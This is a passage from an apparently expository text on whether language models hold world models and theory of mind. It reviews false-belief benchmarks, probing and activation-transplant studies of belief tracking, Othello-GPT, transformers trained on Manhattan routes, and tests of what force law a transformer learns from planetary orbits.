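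De Haan and colleagues argue more generally that reasoning makes models better at finding answers they could already have found, rather than giving them a new ability. Switching off Claude's reasoning changes more than one thing about how the model works, so the evidence is suggestive at best. They support their argument with scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues had collected on a rephrased version of ToMi, a large set of artificial stories similar to Sally's. The scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, which lets the user choose how much it reasons, support a less favorable conclusion.

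| Reasoning effort of o3-mini | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about characters with false beliefs but much worse on those about characters with true beliefs, so its average didn't change. It had become more inclined to attribute false beliefs without getting better at telling when a character has one. The false-belief questions alone would have suggested a dramatic improvement in theory of mind. This didn't happen with every model. With more effort, OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs and stayed above 95% on false ones.

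### A wider set of tasks

False-belief stories are only a small part of what psychologists use to study theory of mind. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted 46 kinds of task into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English and tested 22 models on them, the newest from late 2025. The best models scored above 80% overall. Scores on the kinds of questions covered by earlier collections clustered between 90% and 100%, so those collections can no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

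The models did much worse on questions about what other people perceive. Their median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the human annotators agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master around the age of six, but only 62% on judging what someone knows from what that person has seen, which children find much easier. The failures on the transparent-container stories also involved inferring what someone knows from what they see, so Tong and colleagues' results make it less likely that those failures came only from ambiguous wording.

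These results also call for caution. The models had to answer immediately with a letter, and reasoning first might have helped. GPT-5.1 helped write most of the questions, and when its answers differed from the annotators', the researchers revised or discarded the question, which may have made the test easier for that model. Some perception tasks were adapted from tests with real objects or pictures, and people can also find a written description of a spatial layout hard to follow. The human figures are rates of agreement between trained annotators, not ordinary people's scores on the test.

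### What changed stories can separate

The simplest surface regularity for these stories is that people look for things where they left them, as in Sally's case. A more elaborate pattern adds an exception for when the text says they learned that the things are elsewhere. The table shows what each of these patterns and an agent model would do on four versions of the object-moving story. It compares these predictions with the scores that Shapira and colleagues report for GPT-4 and that de Haan and colleagues report for the four reasoning models.

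| Version | Simple pattern | Pattern with exception | Agent model | GPT-4 | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the character | Right | Right | Right | 97.5% | 100% |
| Someone tells the character | Wrong | Right | Right | 83.3% | 100% |
| Transparent containers | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0% | 12.5% |
| Object on the containers | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0% | 0% |

The scores rule out the simple pattern, but they fit two other explanations equally well. One is the pattern with an exception. The other is that the language model has a working agent model that derives behaviour from beliefs, but is poor at inferring those beliefs from what a character can see. It would then predict behaviour correctly whenever the text stated what the character had learned, and would give the same answers as the pattern with an exception in all four rows. More stories with transparent containers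 won't distinguish the two explanations. Stories that explicitly state that the character learns the truth in an odd way, such as from wet footprints, a smell of fish or a neighbour's gossip, might do so. A stored exception should cover some of these cases and not others, so equal success on all of them would be hard to explain with a stored list of exceptions.

Contamination, meaning the presence of test material in the training data, makes all of these results harder to interpret. New stories prevent a model from reciting memorised answers, but they keep the structure of the old ones, and Claude's remark about a classic task shows that a model can recognise it. Familiarity raises scores on the standard story and may lower them on a changed story, if the model repeats the standard answer. A model with a large gap between the two scores might therefore still have followed the character's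 belief if the story had looked less familiar.

Because the changed stories are now public too, later success on transparent bags is weaker evidence than success in early 2023 would have been. Ullman apologises in a footnote for probably spoiling his own test. He declined to publish a systematic way of generating more changes because he worried that a model trained on enough of them would handle the likely questions without anyone finding out what it had learned. Shapira and colleagues found that models did best on the oldest datasets, which could reflect contamination or just that researchers keep writing harder tests. They also point out that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from one well-known benchmark. Researchers can check for contamination properly in models with open training data, such as OLMo 2. Trott and colleagues' passages had been available since 2023, but contamination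 would most likely have raised the models' scores, so it can't easily explain why those scores were lower than people's.

The object-moving stories also don't test whether a model can track what a character wants, because the character always wants to find the object. If John were allergic to cats and wanted to avoid this one, he would stay away from the basket, where he wrongly believes it is, and might go straight to the box. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that models can't be assumed to reason well about desires. The models averaged about 95% on stories about people with several desires, but only about 60% on an adaptation of a task that psychologists use with toddlers, which involves recognising that someone else may like a food that one finds disgusting.

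## Representations of beliefs inside language models

A stored pattern with exceptions and an agent model that is poor at inferring what characters can see would give similar answers to changed false-belief stories, but they work differently inside the network. Unlike a stored pattern, an agent model needs a representation of where Adu thinks the flower is, separate from where it really is, and its predictions should change when that representation changes. When a language model's parameters are public, researchers can record and alter its activations as it processes a story.

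### What a probe can show

To train a probe for belief, researchers run the language model on many stories about Sally, record a list of activations x for each one, and label the story 1 if she thinks the ball is in the basket and 0 if she doesn't. The probe then computes a probability

p = σ(w · x + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model alone. If the probe labels new stories correctly, the activations carry information that goes along with Sally's belief.

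The information a probe detects may still be about something other than truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier test of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to tell whether a model represents a sentence as true. The probes were very accurate on the original sentences, which contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected a property that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

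A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers alter the model's internal representations and see how its output changes, as Andreas did in his toy encyclopedia experiment. Damage to almost any part of a network will change its output, so the hypothesis has to predict what the new output will be.

### Noor and the milk pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tried both methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories from a collection called BigToM. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows each version.

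| Noor | Statement | True in fact | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Misses the swap | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| Misses the swap | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

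The last column is harder to predict because this kind of probe can only add up evidence. If a head carried only two separate facts, whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names, the best probe would get three of the four rows right, or 75% if the rows are equally common. Heads whose probes exceed 80% therefore probably carry some information about the combination of the two facts, which a representation of Noor's belief would have to contain.

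Mistral seldom used this information in its answers. Zhu and colleagues asked it to choose which of two beliefs a character held, and it was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the change and 33% if the character hadn't. They then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in a fixed direction while the model answered. The table gives the share of correct answers, and the last column counts a story only if the model got both versions right.

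| Direction of the push | Character saw | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "True according to the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "True according to the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The push was the same for both versions of a story, so it gave Mistral no information about which version it was processing. The model must already have distinguished them internally but been biased towards what was actually true, and the last push in the table partly corrected that bias. A second model, DeepSeek-7B, gained much less. Its score rose from 47% to 74% when the character had missed the change but fell from 73% to 63% when the character had seen it, and its score for getting both versions right went from 37% to 38%.

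It is less clear whether the successful push altered a representation of belief. The push towards "true according to the character" had no effect, and Zhu and colleagues think information about the true state may have overpowered it. The direction that worked came from a different probe, which sorted the cases into the four rows of Noor's table. A probe can do that by adding up the two separate facts, without any information about their combination. The direction may therefore have represented little more than "the character didn't see", which would also push a model towards the right answers in false-belief stories.

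Applying the direction taken from the belief questions to questions about a character's next action also raised Mistral's accuracy in the false-belief versions, from 30% to 40%. This is some evidence that the model predicts beliefs and actions from shared information, though the effect is modest and all the stories come from the same collection.

Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues extended this work to more models in 2024. According to van Duijn and colleagues' summary of the findings, larger and instruction-tuned models represent characters' beliefs better. But these representations shift when the wording of the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, while representations of the true state are fairly stable. So the fragility that Ullman and others found in models' answers also appears in internal representations of beliefs.

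### Two fillings and two lookbacks

Probing and pushing a model's activations reveals little about how it gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole path for one kind of story. They wrote a dataset called CausalToM, in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must answer questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" Before the story, the researchers tell the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

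Most smaller models did badly at this. The researchers studied three that did well, all instruction-tuned.

| Model | Neither character can see the other | The text says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88% | 97% |

They found that the models rely on an operation they call a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to the coat and gives the other half to its owner, who later exchanges it for the coat. In a lookback, the network makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, travels to a later token. An attention head compares the later token with each earlier one by computing

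attention ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

where q is a list of d numbers derived from the later token and k is a similar list from the earlier one. A matching pointer and address make q · k large, so the head attends to that earlier token and brings its payload forward.

With the question about Carla's cup, Llama-3-70B goes through these steps. The layer numbers are out of 80.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the words for people and containers carry labels for their order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first container and the cup the second.
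2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these labels are present at the words for the drinks. "Coffee" now has the address "second character, second container", next to the payload "second drink".
3. By layer 34, copies of the labels for Carla and the cup have moved from the question to the last token, the colon after "Answer". This pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the payload "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
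4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds the label "second drink" but not yet the word "coffee". Between layers 52 and 56, the label serves as a new pointer and retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is "first character, second container". Neither drink has that address, and the right answer is "unknown".

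### An answer found in neither story

The evidence for these steps comes from experiments that run the model on two stories, copy activations from the first run into the second at a particular token and layer, and let the second run continue.

In the most informative experiment, the receiving story is the one above, where the answer is "coffee". The donor story reverses the order and changes the drinks, so Carla first fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with something else. The question is the same, but the answer is "tea". The researchers copy the activations at the final colon from the donor story into the receiving story.

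If the colon already holds the answer, the receiving run should now produce "tea". If it holds nothing relevant, the run should still produce "coffee". If it holds a pointer, the run should produce "beer", an answer neither run would have given by itself. This is because Carla's drink is the first one mentioned in the donor story, so the pointer is "first drink", and the first drink in the receiving story is Bob's beer.

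With transplants between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". With transplants after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. These answers are much stronger evidence than a change in a score, because a general disturbance wouldn't make the model choose the one drink that the hypothesis predicts. The switch from "beer" to "tea" is also what we would expect if the model had replaced the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

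Two further experiments support the earlier steps. When the researchers replaced the activations at the two drinks with those from a story whose sentences were in the opposite order, the model answered with the other drink, and the effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. Transplanting the order labels at the characters and containers also changed the answer, in layers 20 to 34, but only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer both received the new labels and still matched, so the answer stayed the same.

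### When Bob can see Carla

In other versions, the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these cases, the visibility lookback, in which the model labels the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the label stays at that sentence, and the model copies another to the question and the answer. When the copies match, attention retrieves information about the observed character.

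To test this, the researchers transplanted activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Transplanting the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Transplanting the activations at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Neither worked in the layers between, because each replaced only one of two matching pieces of information. Transplanting both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards.

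The payload of this lookback is less certain. It may be Carla's order label, which would let the model look up her drink when answering a question about Bob's beliefs. Consistent with this, the transplant worked less often when the researchers blocked the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences. But because the test used only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what the payload represents.

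### Minds or bookkeeping

The experiments are narrow. Each used 80 pairs of stories that were built from a few templates and that the model already answered correctly. The results therefore describe how the model succeeds when it does, and can't explain its failures on transparent containers. No character in CausalToM has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, where characters like Noor do have false beliefs.

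A sceptic could argue that the lookbacks aren't about minds at all. When neither character can see the other, Carla believes the cup contains whatever she put in it, so a network could answer questions about her beliefs just by binding items in a text together, as it might bind owners to their cars and cars to their colours. Earlier research had found similar labels in tasks that only require keeping track of objects, and Prakash and colleagues themselves think lookbacks have a basic role in reasoning about context. Even the visibility lookback could be a rule for merging two lists, which the instructions nearly state.

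Someone who thinks language models learn models of agents can accept all of this. Any system that keeps track of beliefs has to record who believes what about which object, and it can use general mechanisms to do so. The important question is whether those records depend on the right things, and in these stories they depended on who had acted and who could observe whom. The mechanism also differs from a store of familiar stories because it works with positions in the text, regardless of the particular names and drinks.

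The defender seems right that belief needs no special machinery, since the definition of an agent model doesn't require any. But the lookbacks supply only part of an agent model. CausalToM explicitly specifies who can observe whom, so the model never has to infer this from a description of the scene, which is where GPT-4 and the reasoning models tended to fail. CausalToM also has no questions about what Bob will do.

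*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* offers some evidence for each view. The study tested models with about 7 billion parameters, from three families, on sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". It found that the models separate belief from reality through how they retrieve a colour rather than where they store it. One small set of activations, the "slot", holds the colour. Copying the slot from another run changes the model's answer about Anna's belief, but it changes answers about the real colour about as strongly, so the slot isn't specific to belief. A separate set, the "router", acts at the point where the question appears and determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. Copying the router from another run can change the answer from "blue" to "red", the real colour in the same story, even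 if the other run's story was about green and yellow cups.

The study also compares beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. In base models, activations that control one kind of belief have 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other. Changing which action the character saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases and had almost no effect on stated beliefs. This is how a belief should behave in an agent model, where different evidence can lead to the same belief and whatever follows depends only on that belief. However, the sentences are simple and again say explicitly who saw what, and the study doesn't test predictions of what characters will do.

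Because these effects appear in base models, later training can't be their only source. *Mechanist* (2026) offers more direct evidence about when such mechanisms arise. It reports attention heads that help to distinguish what is true from what someone believes in Pythia-1B, a small base model with saved copies from throughout its training. During pretraining, the model's ability to make this distinction and the effect of switching those heads off developed together. Similar heads turned up in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo. So next-token prediction alone can apparently produce components that handle statements of belief, although this doesn't show that it produces the ability to infer what someone believes from what they have seen.

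### Eighty thousand parameters

The studies discussed so far change activations while the model runs. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed the model's parameters instead. They estimated how sharply changing each parameter would increase errors on theory-of-mind stories, and did the same for ordinary text. They then selected the parameters that were among the most important for the stories but not among the most important for ordinary text, and replaced each with the average of the other parameters in its matrix.

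Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, substantially lowered scores on false-belief tasks and their controls but hardly reduced the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Random changes didn't substantially lower the scores.

Damaging these parameters also made models worse at copying a repeated sequence of tokens and at answering general exam questions, so the result doesn't show that theory of mind resides in them. Most of the sensitive parameters affect how attention heads compare tokens, and they are closely connected with rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding each token's position in the text. In models that don't use this method, Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters that clearly lowered theory-of-mind scores when altered, and the scores of one such model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, improved.

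The damage probably disrupted the models' ability to find the right place in a text. A model that can't tell which words belong together will fail a question about Sally, and many other questions too. This fits the lookback account, in which answering belief questions depends on attention heads that match one token with another, but it doesn't favour either view of what the lookbacks represent. The size of the effect may also be overstated, since the researchers tried several amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that lowered the scores most.

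### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. They intend the standards for a model's own beliefs about the world, but the standards also apply to beliefs the model attributes to a character if we replace truth with what the character has reason to think.

*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly right when the system should get them right. The best heads in Mistral meet this requirement moderately well for characters such as Noor. The lookbacks do better, but only because the researchers selected stories that the model had answered correctly.

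*Coherence* requires that the beliefs fit together logically and stay the same when the text is rephrased. A model that represents Bob as believing the bottle contains beer should also represent him as not believing it is empty, and the representation should not change if the story calls him "the waiter". The evidence is weakest for this requirement. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements, and irrelevant changes of wording disturbed the representations that Bortoletto and colleagues studied. The transplant experiments used fixed templates, so they provide little evidence about coherence.

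*Uniformity* requires the same kind of representation across different subjects. The results are mixed. The slot for colours also worked for materials, lookbacks appeared in three models and two sets of stories, and the direction Zhu and colleagues found for beliefs carried over to actions. But the stories' subjects, such as milk pitchers, bottles and painted cups, are similar. A stricter test would transplant a pointer or a router from a story about a cup into one about a rumour, a debt or a marriage. A patchwork of partial models should fail this test more often than a general agent model.

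*Use* requires that the system rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. The transplants meet this standard best, because the models' answers changed in specific ways that the researchers had predicted. But the models used the representations only to answer questions about beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a harder test that, to their knowledge, nobody has done. Researchers would alter a represented belief while a model plays a game such as Hanabi, a card game in which players have to work out what their partners know without being asked about it.

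By these standards, some language models partially represent what characters believe and use these representations to answer simple questions. This conflicts with the crudest version of the surface-regularities view, because a language model that had only stored patterns about where people look wouldn't need to represent beliefs separately from reality. Representing beliefs is not enough for a model of an agent, which must also include the agent's goals.

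### Goals

These studies contain far less evidence about goals than about beliefs. Bob and Carla have no goal except to complete an order, and Anna has none. Noor does want something, and Zhu and colleagues found that the direction they used for steering responds to words that state a character's desire. This is weak evidence that the model represents the desire, because the sentence about what Noor wants also mentions oat milk, and a representation of her belief about the milk might respond to the same sentence. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is closer to a represented goal, if praising a product counts as one, but it concerns a reviewer and is not connected to any belief about how to achieve something.

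Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would behave very differently. So even if we know what a model represents about Noor's beliefs, we can't tell from that alone what it should predict she will do, because her actions also depend on her goals.

Researchers could extend the transplant method to goals. Suppose Noor believes that the left jug holds oat milk and the right jug holds almond milk. She wants oat milk, so she will take the left jug. In a donor story, she believes that the left jug holds almond milk and the right jug holds oat milk. She wants almond milk, so she will again take the left jug. If the model represents her goal separately from her beliefs, transplanting the goal from the donor story should make Noor want almond milk while she still believes that it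 is in the right jug. The model should then predict that she takes the right jug, even though it would predict the left jug in both stories without the transplant. This result would be direct evidence that the model derives an action from a belief and a goal, which observers often can't establish from behaviour alone.

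## World models in board games, street maps and planetary orbits

Anyone with a record of the moves in a board game can work out the exact position, whereas people can disagree about what Noor believes and wants. A taxi's location in a city and the force on a simulated planet can also be worked out exactly. Researchers have therefore trained networks to predict the next token in sequences of moves, turns or coordinates, and checked whether the networks that predict accurately also have a coherent world model.

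### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "C5", with no information about the rules, the colours or the board. In new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising the games can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

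Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, against about 26% on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes did poorly. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When they trained linear probes to make this distinction, accuracy reached 99.6%.

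The board representation also affects the network's predictions. When Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's output for one tile changed, the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. If the change had not affected the predictions, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, which can't have appeared in the training data.

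### A board computed by local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on reverse-engineering Othello-GPT, found evidence that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. A person would instead update the board with one general procedure, looking in all eight directions from the new disc and flipping any unbroken line of opposing discs that ends in a disc of the mover's colour.

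One such rule might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 and C4 now belong to that player. This will often be right, because every move has to capture something and a disc on the edge can capture in only five directions. It will be wrong if the disc at A4 captured along a diagonal instead, and other rules then have to correct it. It also doesn't apply to A5, B5 and C5, which need their own rule.

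The report doesn't rule out that the network has also learned a single general algorithm. A commenter on the same post suggested that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, a sign that it uses shortcuts. This is perhaps because most of the few remaining empty tiles are legal moves. Altering the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts.

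At least one game-playing network relies on more than such rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela represents the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. However, Leela was trained to win games rather than to predict game records.

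Othello-GPT therefore resembles the patchwork of partial models described earlier. Its local rules produce an accurate representation of the board, which guides its predictions, but the rules may be wrong for sequences of moves unlike those in training.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows tall, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

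Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each route lists a starting point and a destination, then the compass direction of every turn. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of taxi rides, and another from random walks through the streets. The researchers then tested whether each transformer treated two routes as equivalent when they had led to the same intersection and had the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one of these routes is also legal after the other, so a transformer with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both, a property they call compression. They also tested what happened when some of the transformer's turns were replaced with random legal ones, as roadworks might force a driver to do.

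| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Whole route is legal, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Whole route is legal, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Whole route is legal, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
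| Whole route is legal, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of the pairs of endpoints it hadn't seen in training. But it couldn't recover when forced off that path, even though a probe could usually identify its location.

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk transformer generate 6,400 routes, then drew a map of the streets those routes would require. Some streets pointed in impossible directions, and others would have had to pass over neighbouring streets. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real Manhattan.

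The results for Othello were similar. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on random games played almost perfectly. Experts and efficient drivers rarely get into odd positions, so records of what they do contain little information about how to recover from them.

### A good map and a lost driver

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* inferred the random-walk transformer's map from its routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same transformer's activations and found a nearly complete map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy and usually recover which intersection each street leads to. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the representation of its current intersection with that of another.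 The transformer then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the change.

The transformer also represents the direction of the destination, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Without this compass, the taxi still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. Following the streets and heading toward the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network.

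The transformer has this map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's location on it. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true location is weak, the transformer can confuse it with another intersection and choose a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were common in the tests but almost absent from training. Strengthening the signal for the correct location after each move raised the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. On rides with adversarial detours, the share rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

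This is a good reply to the claim that the random-walk transformer has an incoherent map, but not to the same claim about the transformer trained on shortest routes. In that transformer, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and it completed none of the rides with detours. Architecture also mattered, though less than the training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* used narrower networks with 48 layers for the Manhattan task, and found that adding layers helped substantially while adding width hardly helped. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, a network of this shape trained on random walks completed 77.5% of the detour rides.

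### The inductive bias probe

Someone who understands a domain can usually learn a new fact about it from a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to design a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data fit many. The test gives the network a new task and looks at how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe examines the network's activations.

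For Othello, the researchers assign each board a label of 0 or 1 at random. They further train the network on 100 sequences of moves with these labels, and have it predict labels for other sequences. Some of those sequences contain the same moves in a different order and lead to the same board. The researchers repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If m(x) is the label that the network predicts for sequence x, two quantities matter:

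Respecting the state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same board)

Distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different boards)

A network that gives every sequence the same label does perfectly on the first test and fails the second. One that generalises from the board should do well on both. It should give a new board the same label whichever moves led to it, though it doesn't have to predict any particular label, since many are possible.

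A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states, with scores rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An identical transformer that was not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not help the network learn other things about the board. The untrained transformer's high scores also suggest that the measure partly reflects something other than knowledge of the game.

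The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is roughly what we would expect from training that rewards only predicting the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found that the Manhattan transformer likewise has similar representations for intersections with the same available turns. They point out that this can coexist with a good map and even makes the network more robust, because if it mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it picks will often still be legal.

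### What force law did the orbits teach?

The best-known application of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to problems Kepler's geometry doesn't cover:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them.

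Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' coordinates. It predicted them almost perfectly for new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. The state of a solar system consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities, which determine the planets' future paths. To test how the transformer generalised, the researchers trained it further on each of 100 small datasets in which the quantity to predict was a simple function of the state. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

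They then trained it to predict the gravitational force itself. Even with examples from our own solar system, its predictions for the rest of the same orbits were poor. With a larger set of solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, among them

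F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula doesn't include distance. The transformer probably doesn't compute these formulas, since symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of numbers. But the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple model with access to the true state, so the transformer's predictions evidently didn't come from one consistent law.

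A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. This may have made the test unfair. To reduce the problem, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, the remaining forces depend only on distance. The researchers also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions implied F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

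### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Each coordinate was sorted into one of 7,000 bins, each a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens didn't indicate which bins were neighbours, so the transformer had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to compute the distance that Newton's law requires.

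Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the transformers could use, and used a linear probe to measure how well the transformers' activations encoded the gravitational force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
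|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the transformer apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done. Given two, it had too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse and represented the force instead. The ellipse-fitting transformer predicted more accurately, because one noisy position matters less among a hundred. So the transformer that better predicted familiar orbits was not the one that represented the cause of the motion.

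This reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent gravitational force from orbits alone, but on an easier task. All the planets orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the transformer never had to infer a mass. The evidence also comes from probes, and although Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian transformer would generalize better beyond its training data, they don't report applying the inductive bias probe to it.

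The difference would matter if a passing star deflected a planet. A predictor that continues the old ellipse would be wrong until it had enough new positions to fit another. A predictor that computes forces could use the planet's new position and velocity immediately, though it would also have to include the star's pull. Similarly, a predictor that extrapolates from a prudent clerk's honest record would predict his conduct well until the owner removed the cameras.

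### From planets to people

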